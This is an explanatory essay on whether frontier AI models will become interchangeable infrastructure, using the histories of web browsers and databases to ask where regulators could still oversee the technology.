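# Will frontier AI become a commodity infrastructure layer, and where could oversight still act?

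## What would it mean for AI to become infrastructure?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them and sell access to businesses and the public. Informed people disagree about whether those companies will keep control of the technology or whether the models will become cheap and interchangeable, as web browsers did. Economists call the change from a distinctive product to an interchangeable one commoditization. It matters to investors because they have paid for the data centres, and to governments because they can supervise a technology only through a firm or facility that handles it.

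Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known description of AI as infrastructure on 11 March 2026, at an investors' conference in Washington. In Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he describes intelligence as a utility like electricity or water, which people would buy from OpenAI on a meter. He thought every company that provides models would end up selling tokens, the small units of text used to measure and price model use, and he wanted to flood the market with them. If supply fell short, he argued, either OpenAI would have nothing to sell, or the price would rise until only rich people could pay, or society would start rationing computing power by central planning, which he expected to go badly. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* pointed out that his interviewer sits on OpenAI's board.

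Four months later, Narayanan and Kapur (2026), in *Up the Stack*, described the same business as a "commodity trap". They argued that the leading models are so similar, and so easy to switch between, that competition will push the price of a token down towards the cost of producing one more, leaving little profit for whoever paid to develop the model. Both views could turn out to be right, because Altman was talking about what buyers would get and Narayanan and Kapur about what sellers would earn.

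### How a model is made and sold

Training a model and running it are separate activities with separate costs. In training, Altman explained, a huge number of chips process data for weeks or months, and the result is "really just a file of numbers". Those numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. Inference is running the file to answer a request. Altman compared training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education, and inference to the second an educated adult then needs to solve a physics problem.

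*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes training as a large capital expense that a developer pays once per generation of models, and inference as an operating cost that recurs billions of times. The hardware also differs. Amazon's cloud business designs one chip for training and another for inference, and Altman said that the chip OpenAI was designing would do inference only.

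Developers usually quote prices per million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words (Watkins, *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, 2026). *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (Axios, 2026) reports that the heaviest user inside OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month, or some 75 billion words at that ratio. Usage can far exceed what a person could read because software agents work through a task in many steps. At each step, they send the model everything they have read so far, and those tokens count again.

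The commodity trap comes from the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Suppose that a training run costs $1 billion and that inference costs the developer $1 per million tokens. At a price of $1.50, the developer has to sell 2,000 trillion tokens to recover the cost of training. OpenAI's heaviest user would take 20,000 months to use that many. If rivals force the price down to $1.05, the developer has to sell ten times as many, and at $1 it never recovers the training cost. It also has to recover the money before a better model draws its customers away. The figures are invented, but Altman described the same problem at OpenAI in August 2025, when he told reporters that the company was profitable on inference and would be "a very profitable company" if it did not pay for training (Willison, 2025).

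Some developers keep the file private. Outsiders can use such a closed model only through the developer's own service or a partner's, and other companies' software reaches it through an API, an interface that accepts requests, returns answers and records usage for billing. Other developers publish the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the open-weight model, run it, alter it, or sell inference from it in competition with the developer. Altman said in March 2026 that the United States led in closed models and China in open ones. Grogan makes the much stronger claim that open-weight models have already caught up with closed ones for most tasks, which many others dispute.

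The AI stack has chips at the bottom, then cloud companies' data centres, then models, then the applications people use. Competition differs from layer to layer, so anyone who calls AI a commodity has to specify the layer. *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy paper on competition in generative AI, found more concentration in the layers nearer the chips than in those nearer the applications, and found business customers buying from several suppliers at once. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* similarly contrasts the chip bottleneck, which it expects to stay concentrated, with the small gap between the leading developers and open-weight models.

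### Product, platform, utility, commodity

People use these four words loosely, but they mean different things. A product is something a maker sells as its own and buyers can tell apart from its rivals, such as a ChatGPT subscription. A platform, such as OpenAI's API, is a product on which other firms build theirs, so its operator sets the terms on which they do business. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) warns that a platform operator that also sells applications has a motive to degrade or deny service to the application makers who depend on it.

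A utility is a standard service that a supplier provides continuously and charges for by the amount used. A commodity is a good that buyers treat as the same whoever supplies it, so sellers have to compete on price. A service can be a utility without being a commodity, and rented computing power was an early example. Simon Wardley, a British researcher on business strategy who then ran a company in that trade, compared it to electricity in a reader's comment. He complained that customers could build their own power station or lease time on somebody else's, but that no grid joined the suppliers and "there exists no market". He was promoting his own remedy, but the distinction between a utility and a commodity is still valid.

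Tokens are less uniform than kilowatt-hours, which are the same from any power station. A token from a large model that reasons at length costs more than one from a small model, as Altman has said, and it may be worth far more to the buyer. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so the same page can produce different token counts.

### The sequence from product to utility

Wardley also proposed the most popular theory of how technologies move from one of these conditions to another. In *The Four Stages of Evolution*, he says that everything passes through four stages, and Verma repeats his definitions of them in *Book Review*. Genesis is the stage of rare and uncertain things. Custom-built things are made individually for a particular setting. Products, including rentals, come from a repeatable process. Commodities, including utilities, are highly standardised and undifferentiated.

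Competition drives the movement. Firms create new things to get ahead of one another, and copy whatever works to keep up, until it becomes common. Wardley's *Finding a path* illustrates this with nuts and bolts. Artisans once made each nut to fit a single bolt. Henry Maudslay's screw-cutting lathe of 1800 cut uniform threads, so one nut fitted many bolts, and the standard parts made it quicker to build ships, guns and more complicated machines.

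The platform appears near the end of the sequence. In API Evangelist's *Conversation with Simon Wardley on Wardley Mapping, the Economics of AI* (2026), Wardley describes a company that turns a product into a utility, exposes it through an API and lets others build on it. Their work gives the company free research, because its billing records show which uses are growing. He says he could see in 2005 that computing was about to become a utility, since buyers were sick of waiting months for a server. He expected Google to lead, but Amazon did.

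Nicholas Carr reached a similar conclusion from the buyer's side in "IT Doesn't Matter" (*Harvard Business Review*, May 2003). He argued that a resource gives a company a lasting advantage when it is scarce, and that computing had become available to everyone, as railways and electric power had before it (Carr 2003, *IT doesn’t matter, part 1*). He added that such technologies can look proprietary at first, while physical limits, intellectual property, high costs or a lack of standards restrict access (Carr 2003, *IT doesn’t matter, part 2*). Before the electric grid, a factory near a generating station had an advantage, and the largest American maker of nuts and bolts set up near Niagara Falls for that reason.

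Three of Carr's four restrictions apply to AI at present. Computing capacity is physically limited. Altman described OpenAI as always short of it, though Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage will pass. Developers of closed models keep their weights secret, and training is expensive. A lack of standards is hardly an obstacle, because routing software already lets a customer send the same request to any of several suppliers.

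All this is a hypothesis about AI, and there are good reasons to be cautious about it. The most obvious gap is timing, since Wardley concedes that one can often say what will happen but not when. Wardley Maps' *Evolution Stages* traces electricity from the "Baghdad Battery" of about 200 AD, which may never have been a battery, to Faraday's generator sixteen centuries later in 1831, and then to a machine for sale just a year after that. Edgar (2017), in *What do Wardley maps really map?*, objects to any use of the scheme for prediction, as if things naturally moved along it.

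Carr's argument is limited in a different way, because it concerns the firms that use a technology. He predicts that they will gain no edge over one another from it, but his essay gives little guidance on whether one company or fifty will supply it. It is also unclear whether frontier models go through the sequence only once. Watkins observes that last year's capability gets cheap while this year's stays expensive, and then the cycle repeats, so each model may become a commodity without the frontier ever becoming one.

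### Interchangeability, price and concentration

People who say AI is becoming a commodity may mean that buyers can switch suppliers without loss, that prices are close to cost, or that many firms share the supply. These claims are often conflated, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Analysts can judge interchangeability by how often customers switch and how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. To judge whether prices are close to cost, they have to decide whether to count inference alone or include a share of training. To judge concentration, they need to count independent suppliers, but the count can mislead because twenty companies may sell inference from the same open-weight model on chips from the same factory.

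Buyers of electricity do not care which generator their power comes from, and profits have historically been thin, but a household has typically had only one company to buy from. Watkins, who doubts that the comparison with AI is very useful for analysis, calls utilities capital-intensive monopolies. Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan's at Princeton, thinks that regulators, rather than the economics of the industry, kept profits down. If he is right, a metered AI industry without a regulator might become a monopoly without the low prices.

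Other industries differ in how much competition they face and how much profit they keep. Narayanan and Kapur give typical net margins of 2 to 4% for airlines, which compete hard for the same passengers. They also cite the near-monopoly and durable profits of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips.

Altman's own forecast, in which models are widely understood but large suppliers are few, is closer to the electricity case than to the airlines. He likened AI to the transistor, a discovery whose principles everyone came to understand, and he expects the principles of AI to "fit on a T-shirt" one day. But he noted that TSMC can still do things nobody else can. He expected AI companies to differ in how well their models fit into people's work and, perhaps most of all, in how much infrastructure they have.

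For a government that wants to supervise AI, concentration matters more directly than price, because it determines how many suppliers the government has to monitor. There could be only one supplier even if the service is cheap and standard, or a hundred even if their services are expensive and distinctive.

### What makes a chokepoint

Gwern's *Laws of Tech* describes firms that dominate one layer of a stack while encouraging so much competition in the neighbouring layers that prices there fall to marginal cost. Buyers then have more money left for the layer the firm controls, and the firm profits from that chokepoint. A company can thus tighten its hold on one layer by commoditizing another, which is a reason to look for chokepoints beyond the model layer even if models do become interchangeable.

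For oversight, a chokepoint is a firm, facility or input that a technology must pass through and where an overseer could observe or stop it. A large market share does not make a company one. Four tests do the sorting:

- Whom can the overseer compel? There has to be an identifiable party within reach of the law. A company with offices and a bank account in the country qualifies, and an anonymous volunteer abroad does not.
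- What can that party see? A company that runs a closed model can read the requests it receives. A chip maker knows who bought the chips and may know nothing of what they are running.
- What can it stop? Closing one abusive customer's account is a far more usable power than switching off a data centre that also serves hospitals.
- What gets past it? Every substitute that customers can reach by another route weakens the other three answers.

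The developer of a closed model does well on the first three. Altman accepted this when he said that companies like his were moving into a "critical infrastructure role" and that society should agree on the rules for them, since such rules require a company that can obey them. The developer of an open-weight model can be just as easy to reach, but there is little to order it to do once it has published the weights, because it can't see how people use their copies or recall them. Grogan counts this permanence as a benefit to governments, because a state that holds the weights does not depend on a vendor's policies. Everyone else who holds the weights benefits in the same way, including a customer whom a closed developer has just cut off. How much that customer loses by switching depends on how far the open-weight model trails the closed one.

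## How did web browsers become free, and who controls them now?

Web browsers, the programs that fetch and display web pages, show that control can stay concentrated even when customers can switch easily. The leading browsers have been free since 1998, and Google publishes most of the code behind its own. Yet dominance has passed from Netscape to Microsoft to Google, and four organisations now decide which websites nearly every browser treats as genuine.

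### Netscape's price and Microsoft's answer

Netscape released Navigator, the first popular graphical browser sold for profit, in December 1994. Microsoft followed with Internet Explorer in July 1995. What happened next is well documented because the US government sued Microsoft in 1998, and Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the US District Court for the District of Columbia set out the facts he considered proved in his *Findings of Fact*.

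Microsoft first planned to sell its browser in a package of extras for Windows 95, but changed its mind because it feared Navigator would weaken Windows. People bought Windows because most programs ran on it, and developers wrote for Windows because people had it. Navigator ran on several operating systems and let developers build on its own interfaces, so if enough of them did, customers might stop caring which operating system they had. Microsoft's executives decided that the best defence was to take users away from Navigator. They gave Internet Explorer away, spent more than $100 million a year on developing it, and expanded the team from five or six programmers to over a thousand. Gwern describes this strategy of making a neighbouring layer cheap to protect one's own.

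By late 1996 the average user could not tell Netscape and Internet Explorer apart in quality. An internal Microsoft review in 1998 complained that the latest Internet Explorer was "seen as a commodity". Netscape's users had no reason to leave, but similar quality was not enough to divide the market evenly, because new users were coming onto the web in large numbers and took whatever browser was in front of them.

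Microsoft pushed people to use its own browser, Internet Explorer. It forbade PC makers to remove the browser from Windows, then mixed browser code into files that Windows needed, so that deleting them would cripple the computer. It also paid the internet provider AOL for each subscriber moved over from Netscape's browser, Navigator. Netscape could still offer downloads or mail out CDs, but downloads intimidated novices on slow connections, and people used fewer than 2% of mailed CDs as intended.

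According to estimates that Microsoft itself used, Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5% to 36%. By late summer 1998, each had around 50%. Microsoft's economist presented survey data suggesting that Internet Explorer had taken share mostly from smaller browsers, but Jackson gave the survey no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions.

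Jackson blamed Microsoft's tactics for how far and how fast browser shares moved, but not for browsers becoming free. IBM had announced in September 1994 that its own operating system would include web browsing at no extra charge, and Jackson accepted that Microsoft might have charged nothing for Internet Explorer in any case. Browsers would probably have become free whatever Microsoft did, but a single browser might not have become dominant.

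Netscape, unlike Microsoft, had no Windows profits to fund its browser. Browser sales fell from about 45% of its revenue in the last quarter of 1996 to about 13% a year later, according to a press release reprinted in Mitchell Baker's *Anyone remember this?* (2008). In that release, dated 22 January 1998, Netscape made its browser free and promised to publish the source code of the next version. It hoped to earn its money from business software and its website instead. Ten months later, it agreed to sell itself to AOL.

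The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Conclusions of Law* (2000) held that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly and had tried to monopolise browsers. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the first conclusion but threw out the second, along with Judge Jackson's order to break up the company. The government then settled. The case did not help Netscape. Jackson had predicted that Internet Explorer would have over 60% of browser use by January 2001, and by 2002 most counts put it above 90%.

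### Firefox, Chrome and Chromium

The code Netscape released outlived the company. Volunteers and former employees built it into Firefox, which the non-profit Mozilla launched in November 2004. Microsoft, which had almost no competition left, had not released a major new version of Internet Explorer since 2001. By late 2009 Firefox had almost a third of worldwide browser use, according to StatCounter, a firm that measures visits to a large sample of websites. Google's Chrome, launched in September 2008, passed Internet Explorer in May 2012 by the same measure and had roughly two-thirds of use by 2025.

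Internet Explorer lost users even though it still came with Windows. When two browsers seemed equal, as in 1997, people kept the one they were given. But once Internet Explorer was plainly slower and more dated than its rivals, tens of millions of people downloaded another browser, which faster connections had made easy.

Google publishes the core of Chrome as an open-source project called Chromium, which anyone may copy and alter. Microsoft (2018) announced that it would rebuild Edge, the successor to Internet Explorer, on that code. It said this would make Edge more compatible with websites and give web developers fewer versions to test against. Mackie (2018), in *Microsoft Turns to Open Source Chromium To Boost Edge Browser*, noted that people might see the move as a big concession to Chrome's dominance. Developers test their sites on the most popular browser first, so a rival with its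 own engine, the software that turns code into a visible page, has to match the leader's quirks as well as the published standards. Microsoft could put Edge on every new Windows PC and still decided that a separate engine was not worth keeping. Besides Google, only Apple and Mozilla maintain a widely used engine.

Microsoft (2025) has since joined a Linux Foundation initiative to support Chromium, but when Google helped launch the initiative, it estimated that it had made about 94% of the previous year's contributions to Chromium. Much of Chrome also lies outside the published code. Mehta (2025) found in *United States v. Google LLC* that Chrome relies on Google's systems for sign-in, automatic updates, translation and warnings about dangerous sites. A company that copies Chromium gets an excellent engine but has to supply or rent these services.

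### Who pays for a free browser

Advertisers pay for free browsers, mostly through search. A browser sends users' searches to a default search engine, which few people change. Google therefore pays browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default. Amit Mehta, the judge in the government's later case against Google, put those payments at more than $26 billion in 2021. Google's advertising revenue that year was over $146 billion, so about 18 cents of each advertising dollar went to these firms.

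Apple received the largest share of Google's payments. An Apple executive testified that Google paid the company $20 billion in 2022, and PhoneArena's *Federal judge rules that Google runs a monopoly* gives the rate as 36% of the search advertising revenue from Apple's browser, Safari. Mozilla also depends on Google for most of its income, although its browser, Firefox, competes with Google's Chrome.

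Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally kept its search monopoly through exclusive default contracts. About half of all American searches went through the defaults those contracts covered, and another fifth went through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves. In September 2025 he barred Google from signing exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome or its Gemini AI app, and from making payments conditional on a placement of more than a year. He also ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He let Google keep Chrome because he found that its dominance did not follow closely enough from its illegal conduct to justify a forced sale, and because he expected a separated Chrome to be a much worse product. He relied heavily on the 2001 appeals ruling that had spared Microsoft from a breakup.

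Mehta also let the payments continue. He reasoned that if he banned them, Apple and the others would probably keep Google as the default anyway because nothing else was as good, and Google would save tens of billions of dollars. Small browser developers might also lose income they depend on. He was more willing to risk allowing the payments because investors were putting hundreds of billions into AI products that might compete with search. In a paper for the Harvard Kennedy School, Eugene Kimmelman objects that Mehta had found the payments central to the monopoly and then declined to ban them. The objection is strong, because an annual contract may change very little if Google can outbid everyone each year. Mehta conceded that the payments could weaken his other remedies, and said he would reconsider if competition did not return.

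Both sides appealed. Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026, PPC Land reports, and wants the whole verdict overturned. It argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). State enforcers want to ban Google from paying for defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The appeals court had set no date for argument when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on 21 October, though the two sides had jointly asked for argument as early as 9 December.

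### How browser makers removed Symantec

The makers of free browsers also took on a regulatory job that no legislature had assigned them, deciding which companies can vouch for a website's identity. When someone opens a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. A certificate authority, usually a private company, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. The browser accepts the certificate only if the signature leads back to an authority on a built-in list. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the main lists. Any authority on a list can vouch for any website, so one careless company endangers sites that have never dealt with it. A criminal who held a false certificate for the bank and could intercept the connection could pose as the bank without triggering a browser warning.

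Symantec, a security company, was among the largest certificate authorities, with about 30% of all valid certificates in early 2015 by Google's estimate. That September, Google noticed that the public logs where authorities record the certificates they issue included some for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec said that employees had made them as tests, and dismissed those responsible. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more unauthorised certificates. Symantec counted 127, but Google's engineers argued on a public mailing list that at least 30,000 were in doubt, because Symantec had let outside partners issue them without proper supervision. Symantec called this exaggerated and said that no consumer had been harmed.

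Google announced its final terms that summer. Symantec had to start issuing new certificates through another company's systems by December 2017. Chrome would reject Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and the rest from October, and Mozilla adopted much the same schedule. In August 2017 Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake of about 30% in DigiCert. Even with more than a year's notice, over 1% of the million most popular websites had not replaced their certificates by October 2018, and Mozilla delayed its last step by several weeks.

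Google and Mozilla used a gentler method on another authority, Entrust, in 2024, after it repeatedly broke rules and failed to keep its promises to improve. Their browsers would refuse new Entrust certificates but keep accepting existing ones until they expired. Entrust sold its public certificate business within a year.

The four chokepoint tests explain why this worked. Browser makers could compel Symantec because its certificates were worthless unless browsers accepted them. They could see in the logs which certificates it issued, but not whether the sites using them were honest, and a fraudster who registers a misleading domain name can still get a valid certificate for it. They could stop Symantec without shutting down the websites that relied on it, although sparing those websites meant waiting 19 months from Google's first proposal to the last rejection.

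The browser makers' decision to reject Symantec's certificates was almost completely effective, which is surprising because Chromium's code is open. Anyone could have published a version that still accepted the certificates. But a website buys a certificate so that nearly all its visitors can connect without a warning, and a modified browser with a few thousand users would not have helped. The browser makers' power came from their combined share of users and did not depend on secrecy.

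Governments can also use this chokepoint, for good or bad purposes, by giving orders to four easily located organisations. In 2024, the European Union adopted a regulation that requires browsers to recognise website certificates from providers approved by its member states. During the drafting, hundreds of security researchers warned that a state could abuse such certificates to intercept traffic, and that browser makers would find it harder to remove a bad provider.

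### What carries over to AI

The strongest lesson is about defaults. If AI models become as hard to tell apart as browsers were in 1997, most people will probably use the one their phone, office software or search engine offers first, and whoever controls that placement will gain more than the developer of a slightly better model. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied his final judgment in the Google search case, Mehta included AI products whose principal functions include answering general questions, so that Google could not carry its dominance over to them.

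Netscape's fate is also relevant to any AI developer that depends on model sales and competes with firms that have other income. The comparison is limited, because a browser runs on the user's machine and costs its maker almost nothing per use, while an AI developer pays for inference on every answer. A free AI service is therefore far more expensive to provide than a free browser.

The comparison between browsers and AI models is weakest on oversight. Attackers find holes in old browser versions and new websites stop working in them, so nearly everyone accepts updates, along with the decisions the maker builds into them. That is how the removal of Symantec's certificates reached people who had never heard of certificates. The developer of a closed model has even more control. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it, and a downloaded copy needs no updates to answer in ten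 years exactly as it does today. Its knowledge will age, and its owner may have to patch the software around it, but neither gives the developer control over the copy.

Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model can also benefit from it without anyone else's acceptance, whereas a website loses its visitors if browsers reject its certificate. An equivalent of the certificate system would have to apply where an AI system needs something from others. For example, a bank or an online shop might demand a credential before letting a software agent spend money. Such a system would not cover a model that writes malicious code on its owner's computer.

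## Why did free databases not put the paid ones out of business?

Databases are the programs organisations use to keep their records, from bank balances to hospital appointments. Good free ones have existed for about thirty years, yet Oracle, the best-known seller of paid databases, still earns billions of dollars a year from customers who could have used a free one. Governments treated databases differently from the other technologies in this history, regulating the organisations that keep personal records and mostly leaving the makers of the software alone.

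### What a database does, and what SQL standardised

A relational database stores information in tables. A shop might have one table of customers and another of orders, with a customer number in both to link each order to the person who placed it. The database also keeps records consistent when something goes wrong. If a bank transfer takes £100 out of one account and the power fails before the money reaches the other, the database undoes the withdrawal.

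Edgar Codd, a researcher at IBM, proposed this design in 1970. Programs at the time had to follow the links between records as the computer stored them, so a change in storage could break the programs. Codd wanted users to state what they needed and let the software work out how to find it. In 1974 his colleagues Donald Chamberlin and Raymond Boyce published a language for this, now known as SQL. To list the shop's customers in Leeds, a programmer writes `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city = 'Leeds'`, and almost any relational database will return the same names.

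IBM was slow to sell the idea, partly because its older database was already profitable. Larry Ellison and two partners founded the company that became Oracle in 1977. They used IBM's published research to build a SQL database and released it in 1979, two years before IBM released its first. SQL became an American national standard in 1986. A US government laboratory tested products against the standard until 1996, and since then sellers have declared their own compliance.

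By the late 1980s a buyer could therefore choose among several products that accepted the same language. Databases looked ready to become a commodity, and free ones soon appeared.

### Free, then rented

A Swedish company released MySQL in 1995, and it became the usual database for websites. PostgreSQL began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and volunteers have developed it under that name since 1996. Anyone may download, use and alter either one.

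Oracle acquired MySQL in 2010, when it bought the computer maker Sun Microsystems. The European Commission had held up the deal for months because the leading seller of paid databases would own its main free competitor. It approved the deal after Oracle made public promises about MySQL, and because it thought PostgreSQL could replace MySQL if necessary.

That judgement has held up well. Oracle cut about half of MySQL's engineers in autumn 2025, according to Vonng (2026), a developer who founded a PostgreSQL business. Nearly 250 people then signed an open letter asking Oracle to hand MySQL to an independent foundation, but Oracle has not agreed. PostgreSQL's main programmers work for several competing companies, so no single company could make a similar cut. OpenAI uses PostgreSQL to serve 800 million users.

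Amazon started renting out MySQL by the hour in 2009. Customers paid nothing for the software, but paid Amazon to install, back up and repair it. Amazon later added PostgreSQL, and its competitors offered similar services. Redgate's *What are the top database platforms in 2026?* (2026) recommends these rented versions as the default for new projects.

The same article gives the research firm Gartner's ranking of database sellers by revenue from 2011 to 2025. Oracle led for eight years and has been third since 2019. Amazon rose from seventh in 2013 to first in 2022 and has stayed there, with Microsoft second. Free software took away Oracle's lead, but much of the money went to companies that rent out databases.

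### Why customers kept paying

SQL covers the common requests, but each seller added its own features. Oracle's programming language, PL/SQL, lets customers store whole procedures inside the database, such as the rules for calculating interest. Those procedures do not run on PostgreSQL without translation. Oracle also treats empty text as a missing value and PostgreSQL does not, so a program moved from one to the other may run without errors and still give different answers.

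Moving live data is risky even after the programs work. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new banking system over a weekend. Many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble reaching their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. Regulators later fined it £48.65 million. TSB changed much more than a database, but few managers would take even a small share of that risk to save on licence fees.

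Amazon's move away from Oracle shows how much work switching databases can take. In October 2019 Amazon announced that its consumer business had moved 75 petabytes of data out of nearly 7,500 Oracle databases, a project that involved more than 100 teams. It said its database costs had fallen by over 60%, though it may have overstated the saving because it was advertising its own services. Even with thousands of engineers and a strong commercial motive, Amazon took years to leave.

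Oracle keeps earning money from a database licence after the sale because customers pay every year for support, which covers repairs, new versions and technical help. According to Oracle's *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies* (2026), the annual fee is a percentage of what the customer paid for the licence. The usual rate is 22%, so a customer who paid the long-standing list price of $47,500 per processor would owe $10,450 a year for each one and pay for the licence again in under five years. Oracle says in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), that substantially all of these customers renew.

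Staff skills are another reason companies keep paid databases. A company that has run Oracle for twenty years employs people who know how to tune and fix an Oracle database, and it would have to retrain or replace them if it switched. Redgate's guide suggests Oracle only for organisations that already use it.

The same accounting note contains good evidence that Oracle's database never became a commodity. Oracle tells investors that it cannot work out a standard price for its licences because it sells the same products at such varied prices. One would expect this if Oracle gives larger discounts to customers who might leave than to those who can't.

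### Old customers and new projects

Oracle does not report its database revenue separately. Oracle (2026) reported total revenue of $67.4 billion for the year to May 2026, including $24.5 billion from software licences and support, 1% less than the year before. The $24.5 billion covers business applications and the Java programming language as well as databases. Some of the decline came from support customers switching to Oracle's cloud, which added $5.4 billion to its annualised cloud revenue over three years.

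Oracle has also begun to run its database inside the data centres of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Revenue from that business grew 353% year on year in the quarter to August 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. Growth that fast means the revenue started small, but three competitors would be unlikely to host Oracle's database if their customers were willing to give it up.

Popularity measures look worse for Oracle, and worse still for MySQL. The DB-Engines ranking scores databases by web searches, job advertisements and online discussion, not by installations. Oracle's score fell from 1,244 in June 2024, according to Statista's *Ranking of the most popular open source database management systems (DBMS) worldwide* (2024), to 1,132 in HelloGitHub's *July 2026 Database Ranking* (2026). MySQL's fell from 1,061 to 846. They still ranked first and second, with PostgreSQL fourth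 at 687. PostgreSQL gained more points than any other database in the first half of 2026, according to Redgate's *DB-Engines* (2026).

Among programmers the change has been much larger. In 2018 about 59% of those who answered the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, had used MySQL, and 33% had used PostgreSQL. By 2025 MySQL had fallen to 40.5% and PostgreSQL had risen to 55.6%. Asked what they wanted to use over the next year, 43.9% chose PostgreSQL, 15.3% MySQL and 4.1% Oracle, according to Stack Overflow's *Databases* (2026).

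Revenue mostly reflects choices that organisations made long ago, while surveys reflect what programmers would choose today. Vonng argues that the databases growing today will become the installed base of the future, which would mean that Oracle is slowly losing ground. That is plausible, but the process has been slow enough for Oracle's revenue to pay for decades of development.

### Who profits when free software is rented?

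Cloud companies could rent out a free database without paying the firm that had written most of it. Three database firms changed their licences to prevent this. MongoDB was the first, in October 2018. Its new licence still let anyone use and alter the software, but a company that sold it as a service had to publish the code of everything it used to run that service. No large cloud company was likely to do so. In January 2019 Amazon released its own substitute, which accepted MongoDB's commands.

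Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, announced a similar change in January 2021 and named Amazon as the reason. Amazon took the last version published under the old licence and continued it as a separate project, known as a fork, called OpenSearch. The company behind Redis, a database that keeps data in memory for speed, changed its licence terms in March 2024. Eight days later the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced a fork called Valkey with backing from Amazon, Google and Oracle.

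The firms had a reasonable complaint, because they paid for most of the development while the cloud companies made much of the money. Their critics replied that volunteers had contributed code, and customers had built on it, believing it would stay free. The new licences protected the firms less than they had hoped, because a licence change covers only future versions and a rich competitor can keep developing the last free one. Elastic in 2024 and Redis in 2025 again offered a recognised open-source licence as an option, but the forks continued. In the 2026 survey, 56% of Valkey's users wanted to keep using it, compared with 51% of Redis's users, although far more programmers overall wanted to use Redis.

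MongoDB did better, with yearly revenue growing from about $270 million to $2 billion in the six years after the change. It is hard to tell how much the new licence contributed, because MongoDB had been renting out its own database since 2016, and cloud companies had already been wary of its previous licence, which required them to share any changes they made.

Developers of open-weight models face the same problem when cloud companies sell inference on them. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 under a licence that required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. A developer can release a later model under stricter terms, but the earlier one stays in circulation.

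### Regulating the organisations that keep the data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and some on any "processor" that handles data for the controller. They must keep the data secure and have a lawful reason for using it. A controller that suffers a serious breach must normally report it to the authorities within 72 hours. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The regulation mentions software makers only in its preamble, which says that governments should encourage them to consider data protection.

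The arrangement does well on the first chokepoint test, which is whether an overseer has someone to compel. An overseer can compel a hospital or a bank because it has an address, a budget and a reputation. PostgreSQL has no owner, and its volunteers could not find out who uses it even if a regulator ordered them to.

Regulators see much less. They can't tell how many databases exist, what is in them or which queries people run, and they depend on complaints, inspections and the organisations' own reports. Intruders got into the reservation system of the Starwood hotel group in 2014, and for four years no authority had any way of knowing. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016, discovered the intrusion in September 2018 and reported it that November. The British regulator estimated it affected 339 million guest records and fined Marriott £18.4 million in 2020.

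Regulators can stop a particular use of data without switching off anyone's database. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about a month. The order worked because OpenAI runs a closed service.

Organisations abroad can evade the law. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photographs it collected online. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it, and the Dutch authority said in 2024 that earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct.

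Leaving the makers alone can also cause harm. In January 2017 criminals wiped tens of thousands of MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. The owners had left them open to the internet without a password, an easy mistake with the default settings of older versions. Later that year MongoDB changed the default so that a new database accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. That change protected more careless users than regulators could have inspected one by one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require many software makers to ship secure default settings from December 2027.

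Regulators can also again oversee a company that sells its database as a service, because it holds its customers' data and becomes a processor under the GDPR. Oracle lists privacy law among the risks to its business.

### How far the parallel with AI goes

AI models already have something like SQL. Many suppliers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a customer can often change models by editing a few lines of code. But the new model may answer the same question differently, so the customer has to test everything again, whereas two databases holding the same records return the same list of customers in Leeds. The shared format therefore guarantees less than SQL did, and leaving Oracle was not easy even with SQL.

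Oracle's customers find it hard to leave because their data and procedures are inside its product. A model doesn't store its customers' records, so a company that keeps its documents, chat histories and staff corrections in its own database can quickly connect them to another model. If it leaves them with the model's developer, it may find switching as hard as Oracle's customers do. Developers therefore have a reason to offer to store them.

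Regulating users could work for AI wherever an identifiable organisation uses a model on people it deals with. If a bank uses an AI model to reject loan applications, a regulator can hold the bank responsible whichever model it chose, just as it would for a data leak whichever database the bank used. This would remain possible even if models became free and interchangeable.

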